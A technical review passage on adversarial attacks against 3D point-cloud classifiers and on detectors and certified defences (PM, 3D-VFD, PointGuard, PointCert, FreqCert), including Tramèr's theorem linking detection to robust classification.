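The detection rates for PM and 3D-VFD all come from fixed attacks, which researchers ran without regard to the detector. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker can mount an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) traces this assumption to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which Claude Shannon put as "The enemy knows the system".

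### The habits of fixed attacks

A detector that does well against a fixed attack may rely on a trait of that attack's results that an attacker could remove while still fooling the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two such traits. Attacks that search for the smallest change stop just past the class boundary, so their results lie abnormally close to it. Attacks that keep maximising the network's error produce inputs that the network misclassifies with abnormally high confidence. An adaptive attack can instead aim for an input with ordinary confidence and an ordinary distance from the boundary.

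Both point cloud detectors could miss new attacks. The best settings for PM differ from one type of attack to another, and 3D-VFD learns to tell benign clouds from those produced by one particular attack.

Testing a detector on other fixed attacks doesn't show whether it will withstand attackers who know of it. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, calibrated an image detector on one attack and tested it on two others. It caught 96.1% and 91.6% of the adversarial images, with false alarm rates of 1.0% and 4.8%. As described below, adaptive attacks later got almost all their adversarial images past the same detector.

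Even adaptive tests can be too weak. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and got past every one with attacks that were consistently simpler than those in the original tests. A common fault in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing the attack's goal to suit the new defence.

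### PM's adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues did test PM against an attack designed for it, which they call a proof of concept. Their plain shifting attack lowers the true class's score for the attacked cloud. The adaptive version lowers that class's average score over 100 perturbed copies of the cloud. The table shows the results at a Chamfer distance of 0.05, where the plain attack leaves PointNet with an accuracy of 9.25%. In each row, the attack and the detector use the same kind of perturbation.

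| Perturbation | Accuracy under adaptive attack | AUROC of SIV, plain attack | AUROC of SIV, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 87.78% | 0.847 | 0.933 |
| Quantisation | 64.23% | 0.859 | 0.838 |
| Gaussian noising | 66.10% | 0.827 | 0.843 |

PM detected the adaptive attack better than the plain one in two of the three cases. Its AUROC stayed between about 0.80 and 0.95 across all the combinations tested, including those where the attack and the detector used different perturbations. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that PM is robust to an attack aimed directly at it.

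The accuracy column undermines that conclusion, because the adaptive attack rarely fooled PointNet. With random sampling, it lowered accuracy only from 89.20% to 87.78%, a loss of about 35 of the 2,468 test clouds, whereas the plain attack fooled PointNet on about 1,970. With only 35 adversarial clouds, the AUROC of 0.933 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.99. Those 35 were probably the clouds easiest to push over a class boundary, and they may have ended up only just past it, where PM works best.

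An attacker who knew about PM would have done better with the plain attack than with the quantisation version of the adaptive attack. The quantisation version fooled PointNet on 25% of shapes, so it could have got no more than 25% through even if PM had missed them all. The plain attack fooled PointNet on 80%, so PM would have had to catch more than 69% of its clouds to let fewer than 25% of shapes through. At a false alarm rate of 5%, PM caught only 61% of the clouds from a milder version of the plain attack, and it does worse on stronger versions.

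Zhang and colleagues suggest that the random-sampling version failed because adversarial clouds transfer badly between different numbers of points, which would make the average gradient very noisy. That may explain why this attack was weak, but it doesn't show that a better one would fail. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an attack can't bring accuracy down to zero even with an unreasonably generous limit on the changes. The plain attack brought accuracy to zero at a distance of 0.06, but the adaptive one has published results only at 0.05, which don't allow this check for PM.

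The adaptive attack also optimized the wrong objective. It lowered the average score of the true class, but PM measures how much the scores of all the classes vary. Suppose an attacked chair scores 0 for "chair" on every copy, while its scores for "table" and "desk" alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. This fully meets the attack's objective, but "table" and "desk" each have a variance of 0.16, which gives an SIV of about 0.11 over the three classes. That is three times the SIV of the adversarial cloud in the earlier worked example, so PM would easily reject the chair. A proper test would use an attack that also tries to keep the detection statistic at a benign level.

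The published AUROC figures also have a problem. They cover every combination of PM's three perturbations and three statistics against three adaptive attacks. For each attack, the CoA figures are identical to four decimal places whichever perturbation PM uses, and so are the CoV figures. Against the random-sampling attack, for example, CoA scores 0.9444 all three times. This is very unlikely to be real, since rounding coordinates and deleting half the points should affect the scores differently, as they do in the results for the plain attack. The eighteen CoA and CoV entries therefore contain only six different values, perhaps because of a copying error. The nine SIV entries differ from each other and range from 0.838 to 0.946.

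### The closest counterpart for images

PM seems to have had no independent adaptive test, but a very similar detector for images, by Roth and colleagues, has had two. It also adds random noise to an input and records how the victim network's outputs change. It uses the raw outputs instead of the scores and measures how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks on average. It rejects the image if any of these leads shrinks too much compared with what is normal for that pair of classes.

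For example, the network might score "cat" above "dog" by 6 on a benign picture of a cat, and by 5.5 when noise is added. If an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat, that lead might be 12 without noise but only 4 with it. The drop of 8 is suspicious and suggests that the true class is "dog".

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the detector caught 99.1% of adversarial images with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, far better than PM has done on point clouds. The adversarial images were farther from the nearest class boundary than clean images were, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Noise still pushed the outputs towards the true class because, according to Roth and colleagues, the true class surrounds an adversarial image in most directions. A detector of this kind can therefore also use the direction in which noise moves the outputs,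 which PM's statistics ignore.

Roth and colleagues ran an adaptive test much like PM's, with an attack that averaged its objective over 100 noisy copies. Unlike the attack on PM, this one still fooled the network almost every time, leaving its accuracy at 2.8%. The detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, at a false alarm rate of 4.5%. On two smaller networks, the detector caught 75.5% and 81.3% of the attacks.

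Two other teams designed attacks to make the network's raw outputs resemble those for a benign image from another class, rather than to push the network as far as possible into a wrong answer. The table shows all three teams' results on CIFAR-10.

| Tested by | Goal of the attack | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Wrong answer | 99.1% |
| Roth and colleagues | Wrong answer on average under noise | 71.4% |
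| Hosseini and colleagues | Wrong answer on average under noise | 48.8–88.2% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Benign-looking outputs, with and without noise | 0–2.2% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Benign-looking outputs without noise | 10–17% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Benign-looking outputs, with and without noise | 0% |

(The ranges come from different settings of the noise. Hosseini and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 5%, so their detector caught fewer attacks than rejecting images at random would have.)

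Tramèr and colleagues explain why averaging over noise was not enough. The detector compares the lead with noise to the lead without it. Averaging raises the lead with noise, but the attack still drives the lead without noise abnormally high, so the gap between the two remains suspicious. They conclude more generally that averaging over a detector's randomness is not enough unless the attack's objective changes too; PM's test averaged but kept the old objective.

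The specific explanation doesn't apply to PM, which treats high and steady confidence as a sign of a benign cloud. If anything, an averaged attack should work better against PM, because scores that stay high for one wrong class on every copy give a low SIV. This is another reason to suspect that the attack in PM's test was poorly optimised.

Adding more kinds of noise didn't help. Roth and colleagues also offered a version of the detector that combines ten noise sources and needs thousands of runs of the network per image. It caught 10% against the simpler of the two attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, while the version with one noise source caught 17%. Each of the ten tests has to be more lenient to keep the false alarm rate the same, as when PM's three perturbations are combined.

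Retraining did not help either. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the fixed statistical test with a small neural network that reads the raw outputs with and without noise. After they trained it on examples of the new attack, it caught 62.7% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. They then adapted the attack to the retrained detector, which caught only 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining against fresh attacks, it still caught only 2.9%. They conclude that nothing fundamental distinguishes the raw outputs of adversarial images from those of benign ones.

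This doesn't prove that PM would fail, because these detectors use the average of the noisy outputs, while SIV uses their spread, and the experiments are on images. An older detector is more similar to SIV because it measures how uncertain the network's predictions become when random parts of the network are switched off. Roth and colleagues report that an adaptive attack by Carlini and Wagner fooled that detector 98% of the time on CIFAR-10. Because such similar detectors failed, PM's results on fixed attacks are not good evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about it.

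A detector might be harder to evade if the victim network is robustly trained. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to imitate the outputs of another class on such a network, so their attack would probably be ineffective against the detector. They leave open whether some other attack would succeed. Nobody appears to have tried PM with a robustly trained point cloud network.

### Adaptive attacks on point clouds

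Sun and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on two point-cloud defences, neither of which rejects inputs. One of them, DUP-Net, removes outliers and then adds points to the surface. It had seemed strong because the original test used clouds made to attack an undefended PointNet. The three figures below are for the complete DUP-Net, tested on clouds from attacks that took increasing account of the defence.

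| Attack designed against | DUP-Net's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PointNet alone | 84.5% |
| PointNet and the step that adds points | 74.7% |
| The whole defence | 0.0% |

The successful attack needed a total displacement of 1.62 on average, about twice the 0.77 of the attack on PointNet alone, although Sun and colleagues say that people could hardly see the difference. DUP-Net also appeared strong partly because of the attack chosen to test it. A standard gradient attack that could change each coordinate by at most 0.01 cut DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%.

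The other defence was GvG-PointNet++, which discards local features that point to the wrong centre. When the attack could change each coordinate by up to 0.05, accuracy fell from 5.4% under the ordinary attack to 0.0% under an adaptive one. The ordinary attack had already defeated the defence almost completely, so this drop is weak evidence of how much adapting the attack helps. The effect is clearer with a tight limit on the total displacement, where accuracy was 25.2% under the ordinary attack and at most 8.5% under the adaptive ones.

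From this, Sun and colleagues conclude that detection fails against an informed attacker with full access to the network. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because neither defence they tested rejects inputs, they didn't test PM, and 3D-VFD did not exist yet. The experiments do show that a step that merely makes gradients hard to compute gives a defence no lasting protection. DUP-Net's outlier removal is such a step, and so is the nearest-neighbour graph that 3D-VFD builds to smooth a cloud.

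In one respect, an informed attacker should find PM easier to evade than 3D-VFD. PM gets all its information from the network under attack, so moving a cloud deep into the wrong class can both change its label and keep its scores steady. Evading 3D-VFD is a separate task, because fooling the network does nothing to make a surface look natural. The attacker has to do both within the same limit on changes to the cloud, which may make the attack succeed less often. This is an inference, and its importance depends on how hard it is to fool a network without disturbing the surface, which recent attacks suggest isn't very hard.

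### Attacks that stay on the surface

An attack can be hard for 3D-VFD to detect even if the attacker doesn't know about 3D-VFD. Many attacks are designed to be invisible to people, who notice points that leave the surface, and 3D-VFD relies on much the same cue.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, pull shifted points back towards the original surface while the attack runs. They compared the result with several older attacks, including GeoA³, which tries to preserve curvature, and SI-Adv, which tries to preserve shape. All of the attacks fooled PointNet every time on ModelNet40. These are the changes in curvature that they caused:

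| Attack on PointNet | Change in curvature (× 0.01) |
|---|---|
| PGD (a standard gradient attack) | 1.62 |
| GeoA³ | 0.40 |
| SI-Adv | 0.27 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.26 |

The new attack changed curvature about a sixth as much as the standard one, but only slightly less than SI-Adv. It also changed curvature the least for the other two networks on ModelNet40, but on ShapeNet Part, a second collection of synthetic shapes, GeoA³ and SI-Adv both changed it less.

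3D-VFD relies on local geometry of this kind, so these attacks leave it less to detect. The attacks may still leave uneven spacing where points have slid along the surface. Tang and colleagues did not test any defence, so it is unknown how much of a trace remains for a detector to find.

*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the changes to the point cloud smaller, mainly by moving each point according to its influence on the network. The best version of the attack fooled PointNet every time on ModelNet40 with an average total displacement of 0.163, compared with 0.561 for SI-Adv. For a cloud of 1,024 points, that is a typical movement of about 0.005 per point. On the real scans in ScanObjectNN, the attack fooled PointNet 99.5% of the time.

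Changes this small should be harder for 3D-VFD to find but easier for PM, if the earlier trends with attack strength hold here.

### Attacks without a victim

Other new attacks start from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic shapes. These attacks need neither the victim's gradients nor its scores.

*NoPain* doesn't even use a substitute network. It compresses each cloud into a short code, looks for places where the collection of codes has a sharp break between different kinds of object, and blends the codes of objects on either side. A decoder then turns the blended code into a new cloud. The better of its two versions fooled PointNet 100% of the time on ModelNet40 and three other networks 83% to 89% of the time. It still had a high success rate when the victim used a defence that repairs the input:

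| Defence | Success against PointNet | Success against DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| SOR | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| DUP-Net | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| IF-Defense | 70.0% | 52.4% |

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, alter a cloud with a diffusion model guided by shapes from other classes. The altered clouds fooled three networks 86% to 87% of the time. They still succeeded 84.7% to 86.2% of the time after SOR and 81.2% to 85.0% after random removal. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues didn't try the stronger repair methods.

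Removing outliers does little against either attack, presumably because the clouds have few of them. Zhao and colleagues describe their clouds as smoother than those of SI-Adv. Both attacks rebuild the object instead of shifting a few points, so a repair method has no small perturbation to undo.

Neither paper tested a detector, although both attacks may leave traces. According to *NoPain*, networks misclassify its clouds because they have "certain unnatural characteristics". Every point comes from the same decoder, so the spacing and smoothness of the points may show a pattern that a trained detector could learn. 3D-VFD would first need examples of such clouds, and an attacker could switch to a different generative model.

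PM might also do fairly well here, because the victim network may give divided scores to a blend of two kinds of object, and such scores tend to vary under noise. An attacker who has no access to the victim can't check for this or correct it. But the blend may also fall well inside the wrong class, where the scores are steady. And if it looks half like a chair and half like a stool, it is debatable whether calling it a stool is a mistake.

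Speed makes these attacks harder to stop by rejection. *NoPain* produces a cloud in about 0.03 seconds, while the older attacks it was compared with take 6 to 52 seconds. An attacker who can keep submitting new clouds needs only one to get through. If a detector caught 90% of adversarial clouds and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A defender could limit this by blocking a sender after a few rejections, but would then also block some honest users whose benign clouds set off false alarms.

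## Is detecting an adversarial point cloud easier than classifying it correctly?

Tramèr proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than correct classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a cloud, while a classifier has to recognise the object despite the attack. If a system rejects or correctly classifies every altered input up to a certain distance from the original, one can use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is right up to half that distance. This classifier is far too slow to use, but the theorem can be used to check whether a detector's published results are plausible.

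### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem treats the detector and the victim network as a single system f, which outputs either a class or ⊥, meaning "rejected". Its robust risk with detection at distance ε is

R_det(ε) = E[ max over X′ with d(X, X′) ≤ ε of 1{f(X) ≠ y or f(X′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

Here X is an original cloud, y is its true class and d is the distance. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and E averages over all shapes. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus this risk. For a classifier that can't reject, the robust risk is

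R(ε) = E[ max over X′ with d(X, X′) ≤ ε of 1{f(X′) ≠ y} ]

Tramèr showed that a detector with R_det(ε) = β yields a classifier with R(ε/2) ≤ β. The classifier has two steps:

1. Run the detector on the incoming cloud. If it accepts the cloud, return the class.
2. If it rejects the cloud, search all clouds within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return the class of that one. If there is none, guess.

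Suppose the detector withstands any change of up to 40 points to a certain chair. An attacker changes 20 points, and the detector rejects the result. The classifier then searches every cloud within 20 changes of the altered one. The original chair is among them and the detector accepts it, so the search can't come back empty. It may find some other cloud first, but that cloud is also within 40 changes of the original:

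d(X, X″) ≤ d(X, X′) + d(X′, X″) ≤ 20 + 20 = 40

This is the triangle inequality, where X″ is the cloud that the search finds. The detector accepts a cloud within 40 changes of the original only if the system labels it "chair", so the answer is right whichever cloud the search finds.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one codeword into the other. But choosing the nearest codeword corrects only one flip, since 000 with two flips might arrive as 011, which is closer to 111. Clean clouds correspond to the codewords, and the attack corresponds to the bit flips.

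The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject every cloud that lies within ε/2 of a cloud the classifier labels differently. Suppose ε is 40 changed points and the detector accepts a chair with 40 changed points as a table. The classifier must then label every cloud within 20 changes of that input "table", including the one halfway back to the original chair. But the halfway cloud is also 20 changes from the original, and the robust classifier labels every cloud within that distance "chair", so the detector cannot have accepted the input.

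Converting a classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean clouds that lie close to a class boundary. The detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. Converting a detector into a classifier does not lower clean accuracy.

Both constructions need an enormous search. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to remove 20 points from a cloud of 1,024, and the search also has to cover added points.

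### Checking published claims

Robust classifiers presumably exist, since people recognise slightly altered images without trouble. Tramèr argues that his slow classifier matters because its construction needs no extra training data, and he cites evidence that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power. He admits that nobody knows whether slow methods could do better.

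He applied the theorem to 14 published image detectors. For each, he estimated robust accuracy with detection from the published results and compared it with that of the best classifier then known at half the distance. The results for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For example, Miller and colleagues' 2019 results amount to a robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. By the theorem, that would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

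Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested their detector on handwritten digits, with a limit on the attacker's changes that was greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. So an attacker could often just submit a genuine image of a different digit.

Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which probably explains the excessive figures. But a modest figure does not prove robustness. The detector by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed the check, with an implied 66% compared with 79% for the best classifier, yet adaptive attacks had already evaded it on almost every image.

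Certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proven, give the factor of two some practical support. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. A separately designed certified detector had 37% at twice that limit, 8/255.

### Replies and extensions

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the converse to build a defence. It combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender trains the classifier after receiving the unlabelled test inputs, including the attacked ones. The defence rejects inputs within ε/3 of a class boundary. In theory, it can tolerate attacks three times as large as transduction alone can, but it may fail to find a suitable classifier.

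In practice, they reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and they compare this with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier at the same distance. By Tramèr's reasoning, the fairer comparison is with a classifier at 4/255, where the best had 79%. So the result doesn't show that rejection gains more than a factor of two. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover their system, which the defender fits anew to each batch of inputs.)

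The theorem also doesn't account for computing time. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) instead limit the computing power of both sides and let the attacker submit any input. They prove that if the stronger side has roughly the square of the weaker side's resources, every learnable classification task has either a single attack that fools every weaker defender or a single defence that holds against every weaker attacker. The proof doesn't identify which exists for a task like ModelNet40.

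They also construct a task in which computation after the input arrives makes a defence provably stronger than any fixed model, given certain cryptographic assumptions. This bears on the question that Tramèr left open, because it shows that slow methods can be more robust in principle. That gives somewhat less reason to distrust a detector that implies a slow robust classifier. However, the task is artificial and, unlike in classification, each input has many valid answers.

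### Which point cloud distances qualify?

The proof requires a metric, meaning a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. The one-sided Chamfer distance, which Zhang and colleagues used to limit their shifting attack on PM, has neither property. If one point in a cloud of 1,024 moves to a distance of 1 from the object, the average distance to the original cloud is about 0.001. If all the other points then move onto that one, each point of the new cloud coincides with a point of the previous cloud, so this second step has a distance of 0. Under the triangle inequality, the final cloud would be within about 0.001 of the original, but its actual distance is 1.

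The theorem therefore doesn't cover PM's results for shifted points. Even if it did, those results would not look suspicious. PM's robust accuracy with detection was at least 74.5% at a Chamfer distance of 0.02, and undefended PointNet keeps 86.58% accuracy against the same attack at half that distance, 0.01.

For added and dropped points, Zhang and colleagues limited the difference in the number of points between the two clouds. This difference obeys the triangle inequality, but it is zero for any two clouds with the same number of points. A limit of 40 would therefore let an attacker replace a chair with a car, which no detector could withstand.

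PointCert's distance, which PointGuard also uses, works better. It is the size of the larger cloud minus the number of shared points, which equals the number of points removed or the number added, whichever is larger. Dropping 40 points gives a distance of 40, as does adding 40. Going through a third cloud can't lower either count, so the triangle inequality holds.

### Forty dropped points

At a 10% false alarm rate, PM's robust accuracy with detection was about 78% against the attack that drops 40 points. If PM did that well against every change of up to 40 points, there would be a slow classifier with 78% robust accuracy against changes of up to 20 points. Undefended PointNet already keeps 83.89% accuracy when the same attack drops 20 points, so PM's result against this attack alone is modest and does not imply a breakthrough.

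The theorem, though, concerns the worst case, and results against one fixed attack provide little evidence about that. It also requires a detector that withstands added points as well as dropped ones. To undo a deletion, the slow classifier has to try adding points, and it might find a cloud with misleading additions that a detector tested only on dropping would accept. Palumbo and colleagues state this condition in their own theorem, which requires that if an attacker can turn one input into another, the reverse change must also be allowed.

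When an attacker can place points anywhere, PointNet does far worse than 83.89%. PointGuard reports that modifying 30 of 2,048 points reduced PointNet's accuracy to 0%, and PointCert found that adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 can lower it substantially. A version of PM that kept 78% against any 40 changes would therefore imply a classifier far better than PointNet. The PM experiments provide no evidence for such a result, and PM's developers never claimed it.

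Attacks that only drop points have so far been a milder threat. Undefended PointNet sometimes had higher accuracy under a dropping attack than PointGuard could guarantee. Both certification teams conclude that existing dropping attacks are too weak. An attack can only suggest how low accuracy might go, so PointNet may also tolerate missing points fairly well.

### No exemption for victim-free detectors

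The theorem applies however the system decides what to reject. It therefore covers PointNet combined with either PM or 3D-VFD, since each combination maps a point cloud to a class or a rejection. PM uses random noise, but the result also extends to randomised systems.

The limit therefore also applies to victim-free detectors. If 3D-VFD withstood every attack up to some distance, a defender could protect an ordinary PointNet through a form of purification, replacing each rejected cloud with a nearby one that 3D-VFD accepts. A robust detector would thus also provide a way to repair adversarial clouds, though not necessarily a fast one, whether or not it uses the victim network's outputs.

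### Rejecting what cannot be certified

A certified classifier makes the converse practical, because the defender can use a proof instead of searching through nearby clouds. The defender accepts a cloud only if the classifier guarantees that changing r points wouldn't change the cloud's label. By the halfway argument above, the resulting detector is robust to changes in 2r points.

For PointGuard's majority vote, Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of 16 points from each cloud of 2,048. If an attacker modifies r of the n points, most subsets of size k contain none of them. The label is safe as long as

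1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) < (p₁ − p₂) / 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n, and p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels. With r = 30, about 79% of subsets contain no modified point, so the winner needs a lead of 42 percentage points. PointGuard correctly classified and certified 69.7% of the ModelNet40 test shapes at that level.

As a detector, it would therefore have a robust accuracy with detection of 69.7% against 60 modified points. Without rejection, a guarantee against 60 modified points would require a lead of 76 percentage points, which far fewer shapes are likely to have.

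For dropped points, PointGuard's guarantee comes with surprisingly little loss of accuracy compared with DUP-Net, an outlier-removal and upsampling defence that has no guarantee. The table compares PointGuard's certified accuracy with DUP-Net's accuracy under a single dropping attack.

| Points dropped (of 2,048) | DUP-Net, one attack | PointGuard, any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.1% | 73.4% |
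| 100 | 67.7% | 64.3% |
| 150 | 57.7% | 53.5% |

PointGuard estimates its vote shares from a sample, so a guarantee may be wrong with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000. An attacker who can submit many clouds might eventually benefit from such an error. PointCert removes this risk by using a hash function to assign each point to one of 400 groups according to its coordinates. An added or dropped point affects one group, and a modified point affects at most two. The number of changes that the label can survive is

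t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂) / (2τ)⌋

where M₁ and M₂ are the votes for the top two labels. The factor τ is 1 if the attacker only adds or only drops points, and 2 otherwise. (The full formula also accounts for ties.) If 300 groups vote "chair" and 100 vote "stool", the label survives 100 dropped points or 50 modified ones.

On clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert certified 79% of shapes against any 50 changes, and therefore against 100 added or 100 dropped points. With settings that gave it similar accuracy on clean clouds, PointGuard certified no shapes at 50 changes. Used as a detector, PointCert would still achieve 79% with 200 points dropped, or 2% of the cloud. PM's 78% was for 3.9% of the cloud, but only against one attack.

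The comparison favours PointCert in one respect, because its clouds are so dense. If a cloud of 1,024 points were split into 400 groups, each group would have two or three points, too few to recognise most objects. A defender would need fewer groups, so each changed point would affect a larger share of the vote.

These detectors need only the victim network's labels, so a customer of a remote service could use them. PointCert takes up to 400 queries and about half a second per cloud. However, it works best if the network was trained on small groups of points, which the customer can't arrange. The guarantee also considerably worsens performance on clean inputs. With PointGuard at r = 30, the system would reject or misclassify 30.3% of clean shapes.

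The newest certified defence against shifted points is FreqCert, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025). Its guarantee limits the total displacement of the points, which is a metric. FreqCert divides a cloud into 32 overlapping groups according to each point's main frequency on a graph of neighbours, and takes a vote among the groups. On ModelNet40, it certifies some shapes up to a displacement of 0.12, so as a detector it would cover up to 0.24 for those shapes. That range includes 0.163, the average displacement that the attack by Chen and colleagues needed.

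FreqCert's guarantee seems to need a further assumption about the network. Its theorems bound how many groups change their membership, but include no condition on the network. The points in a group can move even if its membership stays the same, and an ordinary network may then label the group differently.

Randomised smoothing, an older method by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, does limit the response to such movements. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, the label can survive a total displacement of

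R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the FreqCert tests, smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02, but those tests used σ = 0.5. Noise that strong moves each point by about 0.8 on average, which destroys an object of radius 1.

With milder noise, smoothing closely resembles PM, but it returns the majority label, whereas PM accepts the network's answer for the original input. Returning the majority label makes a proof possible. At σ = 0.02, a typical setting for PM, a cloud that keeps its label on 99% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.047. The corresponding detector would cover displacements up to 0.093, well short of 0.163. Raising σ to 0.05 would extend the range to 0.23, provided that the network could still give 99% of the noisier copies the same label.
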